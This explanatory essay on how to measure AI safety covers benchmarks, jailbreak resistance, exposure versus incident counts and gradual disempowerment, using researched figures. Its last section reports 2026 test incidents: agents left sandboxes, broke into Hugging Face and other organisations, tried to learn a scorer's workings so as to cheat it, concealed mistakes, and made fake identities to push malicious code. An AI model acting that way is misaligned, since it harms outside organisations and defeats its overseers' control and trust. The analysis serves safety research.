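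A company could measure its defences by the share of staff who fall for a simulated attack, and its ability to recover by the number of hours it takes to restore its systems from a backup. Nobody appears to collect such figures regularly to track how well a whole country is adapting to AI. The nearest substitute is the survey of 272 experts' opinions.

Measuring harm is a slower way to check whether a society has adapted to a technology. Bernardi and colleagues cite the rise and later fall of collisions between cars and pedestrians in Britain as an example of such adaptation. A record like this can confirm adaptation only after many people have been hurt, and it needs a denominator, such as the distance people walk. It also can't measure what Bernardi and colleagues call resilience, the capacity to adapt to whatever comes next.

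### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time available to adapt an "adaptation buffer". She considers using this time well more realistic than trying to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, the buffer runs from the first demonstration of a capability until it becomes widely accessible. The UK AI Security Institute instead counts the buffer from when defenders know of a capability or anticipate it, so under its definition a developer could shorten the buffer by keeping a discovery secret.

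Nobody appears to measure the buffer for particular dangerous capabilities. The closest proxy is the institute's estimate of how long open models take to match the best closed ones. In late 2025, the lag was about four months on an index of general benchmarks and at most eight months on METR's measure of the length of tasks models can complete.

The proxy could underestimate or overestimate the buffer. Leaving out the closed models that had no open equivalent yet makes the average lag look shorter than it is. But attackers don't have to wait for an open model if they can jailbreak a closed one. Where a jailbreak costs $58, the buffer may last only until the closed model's release.

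Whether defenders finish in time also matters more than the length of the buffer. If hospitals need 12 months to replace vulnerable software and the buffer is 8 months, they are unprotected for 4 months. If the buffer then shrinks to 6 months but hospitals learn to replace the software in 5, they are better off, although someone tracking only the buffer would conclude that the danger had grown. A useful indicator would therefore subtract the time defenders need from the time they have.

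### More flaws or more searching

The number of known weaknesses is an unreliable measure of vulnerability because it depends on how hard people look. FAR.AI's expert attackers found many more jailbreaks in models that had not changed. If a developer starts paying outsiders for every flaw they report, its count will probably rise while its product becomes safer.

Ecologists have a method for estimating fish in a lake that can help here. If two teams search a system independently, and one finds 30 flaws, the other 40, and 12 of the flaws are the same, the estimated total is

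30 × 40 / 12 = 100.

Together, the two teams have found 58 different flaws out of an estimated 100, so about 42 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, which increases the overlap between their findings. But an estimate of remaining flaws is still a better guide to vulnerability than a count of those already found.

### Safety scores that follow capability

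A developer may also report higher scores on safety benchmarks as evidence that its models are less vulnerable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such scores measure anything separate from general capability. It combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into one capability score per model, using the weighting that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. The paper then calculated the correlation between each safety benchmark's ranking of the models and their ranking by capability score, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

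| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating social groups equally (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

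The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the first three safety benchmarks were no more distinct from capability than another capability test would be. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains.

An improvement on a safety benchmark can be real even if scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions misleads fewer people, whatever caused the change. But the better score does not show that protection is keeping up with capability, because it would have risen even if nobody had worked on safety.

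The strong negative result for weapons knowledge is unsurprising, since more capable models know more, and it describes the hazard rather than the vulnerability. Yu and colleagues similarly point out that a safety benchmark may rate GPT-5 as less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not have designed a weapon. The jailbreak results need more caution because, with only 26 models, chance could easily produce a correlation anywhere between about -0.39 and 0.39. They show that greater capability did not bring greater resistance, but they are weak evidence that it reduced resistance.

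Later evidence supports that reading. The UK AI Security Institute analysed data from a public competition to attack AI agents and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. It attributes most of the difference to how much work developers put into their defences. Resistance to attack is therefore a better sign of safety work than a score on TruthfulQA.

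Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, brought the question up to date by running four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, shows a model records of what agents did and asks whether each was unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

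2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69,

which is higher than 5 of the 21 models with valid results. Whether the benchmark follows capability also depends on the score chosen. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16.

The benchmarks gave conflicting results about which models were safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of them, Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it was the worst at recognising harmless records, identifying only 4% correctly. AgentHarm's score does not distinguish an agent that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so a weak model can look safe because it is incompetent. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark, and their results also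 show that small samples can mislead. The correlation between AgentHarm and R-Judge was −0.64 with 7 models but 0.02 with 18.

### Tuning to the test

Developers can also improve a score by practising on the test. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Claude models had come close to the maximum score on an older prompt-injection benchmark, so Anthropic replaced it with one it had developed with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The new benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts, compared with 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer. The scores alone can't show whether Anthropic has better defences or trained its models on attacks similar to those in a test it helped to design.

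Anthropic also ran Opus 4.8 on the new benchmark, so the fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between the two models reflects a fair comparison. The 33.6% for Opus 4.5 came from an earlier benchmark and doesn't belong in the same series.

A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the model succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%. This bound assumes that the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will try, but real attackers look for whatever the test left out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

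Testers can make tuning harder by keeping some attacks secret, as FAR.AI does, and by recruiting new attackers each year. They should also retest the previous year's model, because attackers improve as well. Suppose experts need 10 hours to defeat a model one year. The next year, they need 4 hours to defeat the same model and 8 hours to defeat its successor. The successor is twice as hard to defeat as the old model, but users of the latest model are less well protected than they were a year earlier.

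## The arguments for measuring events and for measuring exposure

Event-centred measurement of AI safety is based on the harmful events that occur. Exposure-centred measurement is based on how much an AI failure could reach and how easily it would do damage, whether or not anything has gone wrong. If a hospital connects an AI agent to its drug-dispensing system and has no accidents for a year, an event-centred measure would show that the hospital is as safe as before, while an exposure-centred measure would show that its patients are in more danger.

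The case for each method rests on several premises, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject others.

### The case for events

1. The purpose of safety is to prevent harm.

On this view, a company that halves its exposure has achieved nothing unless fewer people eventually get hurt. Standard definitions of risk also refer to events. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* cites Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 definition, which describes a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. An agent's access to a payment system matters only because of the scenarios in which money goes missing.

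Critics can answer that an absence of harm may be luck rather than safety. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has caused no harm, but the journey was still unsafe. The reply is that luck averages out: if ten thousand people drive drunk, some will crash, and the accident record will show it. This reply works for common harms, but the record of disasters is too short for luck to average out. We should still care about harm, but that doesn't establish that we should measure safety by counting past harms.

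2. Outsiders can check events.

A wrongful arrest leaves court papers and a crash leaves a damaged car, so a journalist can find out what happened without the developer's help. General warnings are much harder to check. Allmendinger and colleagues reproduce part of a quarterly filing from 30 April 2026 in which a company makes two statements that no later event could show to be false. The company warns of risks "including prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" and adds that its protective measures "will not provide absolute security".

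However, outsiders can check only the events they hear about, and reporting is patchy. A data leak inside a company, for example, may stay secret for years. Outsiders can also test some vulnerabilities themselves, since anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a public chatbot. Supporters of event-centred measurement can reply that a successful jailbreak shows only that a failure is possible, while an event shows that it happened under real conditions and what damage it did. That advantage is real for individual events but doesn't extend to totals, because checking every case in a database doesn't uncover the cases missing from it.

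3. Events support liability and learning.

A claim for damages normally needs a victim, a loss and a cause, and a well-documented event has all three. Engineers can use the same details to design safety tests. McGregor and colleagues planned to compile large sets of inputs that had led to harm, drawn from repeated failures of the same system, and expected developers throughout the industry to build tests from them.

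The drawback of learning from incidents is that somebody has to get hurt first. McGregor and colleagues call their definition of an incident "eventy", and they list issues separately so that people can also learn from dangers that have not yet hurt anyone.

The best reply is that events motivate people to fix weaknesses. Engineers may have hundreds of weaknesses to address, and an injury can settle which one to fix first. A developer facing a lawsuit also has a stronger reason to act than one who has read a worrying paper. This is a good argument for making full use of events when they happen, but not for waiting for them.

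4. Other indicators are only as good as their record of predicting events.

If organisations with high vulnerability scores suffered no more harm than those with low ones, the scores would be worthless. Anyone who proposes such a score should therefore show that it predicts harm.

A useful warning can be hard to validate, because people who act on it may prevent the harm it predicted. Suppose an audit finds that 20 of 100 hospitals have no working backups. If nobody acts, computer failures will close 10 of those 20 hospitals for more than a week, but only 4 of the other 80. The closure rates would be 50% and 5%, and the audit would look like an excellent predictor. But if all 20 hospitals install backups after reading the audit and only 1 of them closes, both groups have a closure rate of 5%, and the audit appears to have no predictive value.

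If a health ministry had money to help only 10 of the 20 hospitals in the first year, it could avoid this problem by choosing the 10 at random and comparing their losses with those of the 10 still waiting. Ordinary computer failures would be enough for the test, so nobody would need to wait for a disaster.

No such test exists for catastrophes. If the premise means that an indicator must have predicted catastrophes, every indicator fails, including incident counts. It is more reasonable to require that an indicator predict the smaller harms we do observe, and to treat its use for larger ones as extrapolation.

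### The case for exposure

In a paper first published in 2018, Liu and colleagues argue that research on existential risk should study exposure and vulnerability. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. They criticise an "event-focus" in this research, the habit of considering only discrete events that would lead fairly quickly to humanity's end.

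Their complaint is about which future dangers people study, not about databases of past incidents. Among AI indicators, it applies most directly to capability thresholds, which concentrate on a few great hazards. It also applies to incident counts, because a database of events omits dangers that build up without an event. The first three premises below come from their paper, and the last two concern what people can measure and change.

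1. A great hazard is sufficient for catastrophe but not necessary.

Liu and colleagues describe a hazard as what kills us and a vulnerability as how we die. A large enough hazard, such as a nuclear war, could bring down a healthy civilisation, but a fragile one might collapse after a minor shock. They compare this to a sandcastle brought down by one more grain of sand, an image they take from the historian Niall Ferguson. They also apply the idea to AI. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda might each be survivable, but together they could leave countries too distrustful to cooperate against a pandemic or climate change.

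The historical evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because past collapses were regional and people elsewhere carried on. Liu and colleagues respond that formerly separate civilisations have merged into one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a similar answer, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere.

The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but it did not cause civilisation to collapse. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, puts the death toll at 6 to 20 million, around 0.1% of the world's population. By the briefing's definition, a global catastrophe would be at least a hundred times worse. The premise is still logically correct, but nobody knows how likely small shocks are to cause a collapse.

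2. Fixing hazards alone can give false security.

Suppose a great hazard has a 1 in 200 chance of striking each year and would certainly cause a collapse. Smaller shocks arrive ten times a year, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a collapse. The yearly risk is about 0.5% from the great hazard and 1% from the small shocks, or 1.5% in total. If governments eliminate the great hazard, two-thirds of the risk remains. If they then relax and neglect repairs, so that each small shock has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a collapse, the total rises to 2%, which is higher than before they eliminated the great hazard.

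Liu and colleagues call this kind of safety "symbolic". They worry especially about simple technical remedies, such as subsidies for AI safety research, because politicians may adopt these to avoid harder reforms.

Liu and colleagues note that reducing vulnerability can also backfire. Particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere might protect people from global warming, but an interruption could do great damage. They also describe AI surveillance that could catch someone engineering a pandemic. The same surveillance could help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or it could reveal the location of nuclear weapons that deter war only while they stay hidden.

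They can accept this objection and keep their conclusion, because they want work on vulnerability to complement work on hazards, not replace it. But the objection does mean that the premise is a reason not to rely on any single indicator, including exposure.

3. Most vulnerabilities come from what people do or fail to do.

Liu and colleagues divide vulnerabilities into four types. The last three correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention.

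| Type | Where the vulnerability comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Existing as human beings | People need constant supplies of food, water and air |
| Passive | Failing to act | There is no asteroid defence programme, although the technology exists |
| Active | Acting without enough care | Computer chips used all over the world share the same security flaws |
| Intentional | Choosing to keep the weakness | Intelligence services leave known flaws in critical software so that they can exploit them |

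Laws and institutions can do little about the first type but much about the others. Passive and active vulnerabilities may also be classed as built, institutional or cultural. For instance, the public may dismiss warnings about AI because newspapers illustrate them with pictures from *The Terminator*. Inspecting software would not reveal this cultural weakness.

The objection is that such a list has no natural end. Liu and colleagues describe their own as "not comprehensive", and it already includes both staple crops and religious belief in the end of the world. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* would add people's ethnicity, education and economic conditions. The categories also overlap. The table of vulnerabilities lists misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability, and the table of exposures lists AI in general. An analyst who counted vulnerabilities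 could therefore raise the total by splitting one entry into several or by listing the same danger twice.

An open-ended list of weaknesses can still be useful for finding problems, as long as nobody treats its length as a measurement. To get a figure that is comparable from year to year, an analyst could pick one harm, such as a week without electricity, and list only the weaknesses that could lead to it. But this approach covers only harms that somebody has already imagined, a limit that Liu and colleagues set out to avoid.

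4. People can measure exposure and vulnerability before harm occurs.

In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) show what this might look like for a whole country. They group indicators into vulnerability, coping capacity (the ability to respond and recover straight after a shock) and adaptive capacity (longer-term policies that reduce the danger). For cyberattacks, the indicators might be the country's reliance on digital services (vulnerability), how widely organisations install software fixes (coping capacity) and how many security specialists are in training (adaptive capacity). When they tried the method on Australia using public data, they found several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and checks on who buys materials for chemical or biological weapons.

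The strongest reason for doubt is that people can choose unvalidated measures to suit themselves. Gandhi and colleagues call their selection of measures "indicative only", and suggest using the number of users of the code-sharing site GitHub to approximate the number of cybersecurity professionals. A government would prefer that measure if it had a large software industry, or a measure of emergency services if those were excellent. Gandhi and colleagues had no agreed standard, so they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough.

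Experts can agree on how vulnerable a group is and still be wrong, because those who read the same papers can share the same mistake. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* agreed that AI users were extremely vulnerable to the centralisation of power, and mostly rated the companies that supply computing power and data as minimally vulnerable. These ratings may well be right, but nobody has compared them with what later happened to either group.

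Analysts can make manipulation harder by publishing their indicators and weights before they collect data and keeping them fixed. But to show that the indicators measure vulnerability, they would have to check them against losses from real failures, so exposure-centred measurement needs event data. Gandhi and colleagues already combine the two kinds of measurement by proposing the number and severity of past cyberattacks as one indicator of vulnerability.

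5. People can reduce exposure and vulnerability before harm occurs.

An administrator can remove an agent's permission to delete files this afternoon. A record of deleted files can only help prevent the next loss.

One objection to measuring exposure is that it tends to rise with the benefits of AI. A hospital gains more from an AI system the more work it hands over, so an exposure index would rise fastest when the technology was most successful, and the quickest way to lower it would be to stop using AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that limiting AI's influence often means giving up something valuable, and that the more people have to give up, the harder they will try to get around the limits.

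People also knowingly accept exposure. Liu and colleagues give the example of New Orleans, where the US government spent billions on rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina, aware that the city would remain unsafe. Residents of San Francisco and Tehran likewise stay in earthquake zones for reasons of culture, history, identity or work.

This objection is much weaker against measures of vulnerability. A backup costs money, but it does not stop an agent from doing useful work. An organisation that wants AI's benefits can therefore let its exposure grow and set targets for how quickly it detects and recovers from failures.

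### Harm without an event

All these premises are easiest to apply to harms that happen at a definite time and place. Kulveit and colleagues describe a harm that might not, gradual disempowerment.

One argument for measuring exposure starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures now serve people's interests fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems did most of the work, less money would go to workers. Governments that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to citizens, as in some oil-rich states today. Each change would make the others harder to reverse, because companies with more economic power can also buy more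 political influence. Eventually, people might permanently lose the ability to direct their own societies, or even to secure basic necessities.

All of this could happen without an AI system rebelling or a sudden leap in capability. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that, in the meantime, the economy could grow quickly while crime fell and public services became more efficient. Someone who judged safety by harmful events could therefore report steady progress.

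An event-centred measure could try to register gradual loss of control by counting the steps. The OECD's monitor did something similar when it recorded job cuts at Barclays as an incident. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as having no "single defining event", but its model of the process still includes an event, "AI displaces human labour". But many of the steps are voluntary and beneficial. A farmer who lets software plan the irrigation has handed over a decision and may be much better off. Kulveit and colleagues say that how to distinguish helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence is an open question. Until someone answers it, a count of steps would mix the two.

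Another possibility is to count small examples of the harm itself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might weaken a user's independence. Two of the researchers, Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. In some conversations Claude supported a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others it wrote entire personal messages, which users appeared to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, but were much more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. The overall problem grew over time.

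Users gave higher ratings to the conversations with more potential for disempowerment. Users are therefore unlikely to complain about these conversations, and a database that relies on complaints or news stories would miss nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations, which let them estimate how common the problem is, so event-centred measurement can get further with gradual harms than its critics may expect. But they measured potential for harm and did not confirm that anybody had become less independent. They also studied only individuals, and a society could lose control of its economy even if every chatbot encouraged its users to think for themselves.

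A third option is to declare an event when a slow trend crosses a threshold, for example when labour's share of national income falls below 40%. This would be an exposure measure with a date attached. Kulveit and colleagues propose several trends that could be used, including AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the share of popular culture that humans create. They concede that few outside reference points exist for judging such figures, and that nobody knows where the tipping points are. Measuring exposure could thus detect the change long before measuring events did, but it would not show how much of the change was harmful.

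Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is an easier case, because it does involve events. It describes many smaller disruptions wearing society down until one of them sets off a collapse. She contrasts this with "decisive" risks, in which a very powerful AI system causes a catastrophe abruptly. Her example is set in 2040, after years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations. A cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, and people are too distrustful and divided to restore order.

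An incident database could record the hacks and fake videos in this story without showing the danger. Suppose a society has 12 disruptions a year, each doing one unit of damage, and can repair 10 units a year. After 25 years, it has 50 units of unrepaired damage. If it collapses at that point, the annual incident count will have stayed at 12 the whole time. A second society with 20 disruptions a year and the means to repair them all would have a worse incident record but no accumulated damage. Kasirzadeh makes a similar comparison with greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor and the danger comes from the total in the atmosphere.

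An exposure-centred measure could in principle track the accumulated damage. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that this is too complex to be practical, but replies that the complexity is an advantage because it draws attention to how problems in different areas interact. She proposes a network of oversight bodies that would share data as financial regulators do. Her proposal explains what a monitoring system would have to achieve, but not how to build one or which early signs would show that a society was close to collapse.

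In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both theories for describing feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that would slow the process. People who feel threatened by a technology organise, protest and vote, so a rising trend in AI's influence could stall or reverse. He also notes that expectations can change the outcome, as when depositors wrongly believe a bank is failing, withdraw their money and cause it to fail. An official index of society's vulnerability to AI could also change the outcome, by provoking panic or reform.

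Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect competition to overcome it, because companies and countries that limit AI would fall behind those that don't. If Jedlička is right, exposure trends are poor forecasts. Visible events would also matter more than the theory of gradual disempowerment suggests, because people find it easier to organise around a scandal than around a slow change in a statistic.

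### The case for measuring capability first

A third group argues for measuring the hazard before events or exposure. For AI, the hazard is mainly what a model can do.

One practical reason to start with hazards is that nobody can say what a society is exposed or vulnerable to without a particular danger in mind. Stauffer and colleagues therefore identify hazards first, then the exposures and vulnerabilities that go with them. They surveyed experts about a United Nations list of 302 hazards and identified 10 that could escalate into a global catastrophe. Starting with hazards limits the list of vulnerabilities, which would otherwise have no natural end.

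The other reason is that a capable enough system may reach things that nobody listed as exposed. Suppose an audit records that an agent has permission to change five databases. That list is accurate for a weak model, which can't get to any others, but a model that can exploit flaws in the company's network might reach another forty. In Kasirzadeh's account of a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system uses the computing power it acquires to get better at acquiring more, until no important part of society is beyond its reach. Liu and colleagues also concede that some hazards are so large that people can only confront them directly.

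This is a serious objection to relying on exposure alone, but AI does not fit easily into a scheme that starts with hazards. Stauffer and colleagues left it out of their 10. They describe AI, like climate change, as a process that can create or amplify hazards, exposures and vulnerabilities at once, so an analyst cannot finish measuring the hazard before moving on to the rest. Liu and colleagues add that human-level intelligence is enough to pose existential risks, so waiting for signs of superhuman ability could mean waiting too long. Capability thresholds would also give little warning of gradual disempowerment, in which every AI system might be following its instructions.

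Which measure should come first depends largely on whether a system can widen its own access. If it can't, a list of its permissions reliably shows what it could damage, and the company can remove permissions at once. As models get better at finding ways past restrictions, the list becomes less reliable and tests of capability become more important. Those tests would show when to stop trusting the list, but not which permissions to remove or which backups to install.

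### Disagreements about facts and about purposes

Some of these disputes are only about words. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four meanings of "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of one, its probability, and the expected loss. If one person calls poor testing "a risk", meaning a cause, and another puts the risk of a wrong answer at 5%, meaning a probability, they may still agree about everything that matters.

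Other disputes are about facts, and better evidence could narrow them.

| Disputed question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Do small AI failures give warning of large ones? | Investigations of whether both have the same causes |
| Do vulnerability scores predict losses? | Losses from ordinary failures in organisations with high and low scores |
| Would people resist a gradual loss of influence? | What happened where AI has already replaced officials or managers |
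| Can a model get past the limits on its access? | Tests in which it tries to do so |

The remaining disagreements are about what safety is for, and data cannot settle them. One is whether it is wrong to put people in danger if no harm follows. Suppose a developer exposes a city to a 1% risk of disaster without telling the residents, and no disaster happens. The residents lost nothing if safety means only the absence of harm, but if it also means freedom from dangers that other people impose, they have a complaint even though there was no event to record.

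Kulveit and colleagues think that losing control over the economy through gradual disempowerment would be an enormous loss even if living standards never fell. Someone who thinks safety is about preventing injury and poverty could accept all their predictions and still not regard the outcome as unsafe. The two would want different indicators, one tracking who makes decisions and the other tracking health and income.

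People also disagree about whether exposure is bad when someone has freely accepted it. A safety regulator might see the rebuilding of New Orleans as a failure, while a resident might say that safety was never meant to outweigh having a home there. People might disagree in the same way about an adult who relies on a chatbot for personal decisions and is happy with the results. Designers who build an index that counts all exposure as bad have taken a side in this disagreement, probably without noticing.

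Finally, what an indicator measures depends on whose safety it covers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts rated how vulnerable human institutions and roles are to risks concerning the welfare of AI systems, but the survey did not list AI systems among those that could be vulnerable. If AI systems can be harmed, a measure restricted to people would miss that harm, however accurate its data.

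## The indicators applied to AI cyber incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that were supposed to be taking tests broke into the computers of real companies. Developers, outside testers and one of the victims published dated accounts, which make it possible to compare what each indicator showed before, during and after the same events.

### What happened

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July some of them reached the internet, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production "workers", the units that process its datasets, and downloaded four private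 code repositories.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July and announced this the next day. The agents had been trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

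On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) reports that both companies had relaxed their models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later found a fourth case, which Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

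OpenAI's disclosures continued through the autumn. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described cases going back to October 2025, including models that concealed mistakes and uploaded files to the public internet. Later in September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images online and interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. Australia's prime minister revealed that the agents had also entered a Medicare statistics portal. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI rejects them, according to the Russian business outlet Inc.

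### A few named cases or tens of thousands

Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Other counts from the same year are much smaller.

| Count | Source | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic | Its models entered outside systems without permission |
| 27 | California's complaint | Losses of control that OpenAI had made public |
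| More than 80 | California's complaint | Losses of control that OpenAI had reported to investigators |
| Tens of thousands | Mills's sources | Steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic |

The definitions account for much of the difference. Mills's sources included failed attempts to get around safeguards, as well as some tests in which a company was trying to make its model misbehave. Most of the episodes are not known to have caused real-world harm. If an agent tries and fails to leave a sealed test, and could not have reached anyone outside, the attempt is evidence of the model's propensity rather than a near miss. Many of the "incidents" in the headline would therefore not count in a database of harms and near harms.

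The number of incidents also depends on how much companies test. Mills's sources said companies ran hundreds of thousands of tests, or more. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs, though Anthropic had designed the tasks so that leaving was the only way to solve them. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. If a company doubled its testing and halved the rate, it would still record 15,000.

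Even when people agree on what happened, they can count it in different units. The attack on Hugging Face can be counted as one attack, about 700 agents, or the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's logs. The UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in its own test, but the AI Incident Database records them as one incident, number 1633. An analyst who counted attacks in June and actions in July would find a large increase even if nothing had changed between the two months.

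The lawsuit allows a rare estimate of the reporting rate. If the complaint is right, OpenAI had made public at most 27 of 80 losses of control, or 34%. The 80 excludes any that OpenAI had not found or had not told investigators about. The tens of thousands of problematic steps are a different kind of event, so they are not a suitable denominator.

Before July, public counts gave little warning, although some of the events had already happened. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that Anthropic's fourth case dated from January. The company missed it in a review of 141,000 test transcripts and found it after scanning about 481 million. The three cases in the first review amount to one per 47,000 transcripts, and the four in the larger scan amount to one per 120 million or so. The apparent rate fell more than 2,500-fold because Anthropic searched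 far more transcripts, not because its models improved.

The reporting rate probably rose after July. Fried and Sabin report that OpenAI now aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. More disclosures in late 2026 could therefore reflect greater openness, more misbehaviour, or both.

Publicity also encourages people to blame AI for unrelated failures. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, and the homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that investigators and the companies attributed the outages to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation. A database that includes allegations could have counted the three outages as AI incidents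 because of this rumour.

### Ten test runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute's test has a clear denominator, unlike most of these counts. *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, or 8.2%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

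| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8.2% |

The overall rate depends on how often the institute ran each model. If it had run only Mythos 5, the rate might have been 21%. The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe, since by the rule of three their combined rate could still be almost 7%.

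The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. The institute says that most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. If the 122 runs had been independent, a 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would extend from about 4.5% to 14%, but they contain less information than independent runs would.

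This rate comes from an unusual test and does not reflect ordinary use. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous behaviour. It had also misconfigured some prompts, which made the challenge falsely appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. Customers cannot buy the models in this configuration, and few ask a model to attack a computer network.

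To estimate a deployment rate, an analyst would need to know how common such conditions are and what happens in other conditions. Let q be the share of real uses that resemble the test, a the rate of unsanctioned actions in those uses, and b the rate in all others. The overall rate is

qa + (1 − q)b.

The institute's result is an estimate of a. Suppose one use in a million resembles the test and b is one in a million. The first term is then 0.08 per million uses and the second is almost exactly 1, so over 90% of unsanctioned actions would come from uses the test did not examine.

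OpenAI's later experiments show how much the conditions can matter. When the company gave models the software and instructions it uses in its products, their tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by more than 99%. This result is preliminary and self-reported, so dividing the institute's 8.2% by 100 would not give a reliable deployment rate.

The rate of misbehaviour also depends on the kind of task. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. If a developer removed impossible tasks from its tests, the rate of misbehaviour might fall sharply without any change in the model.

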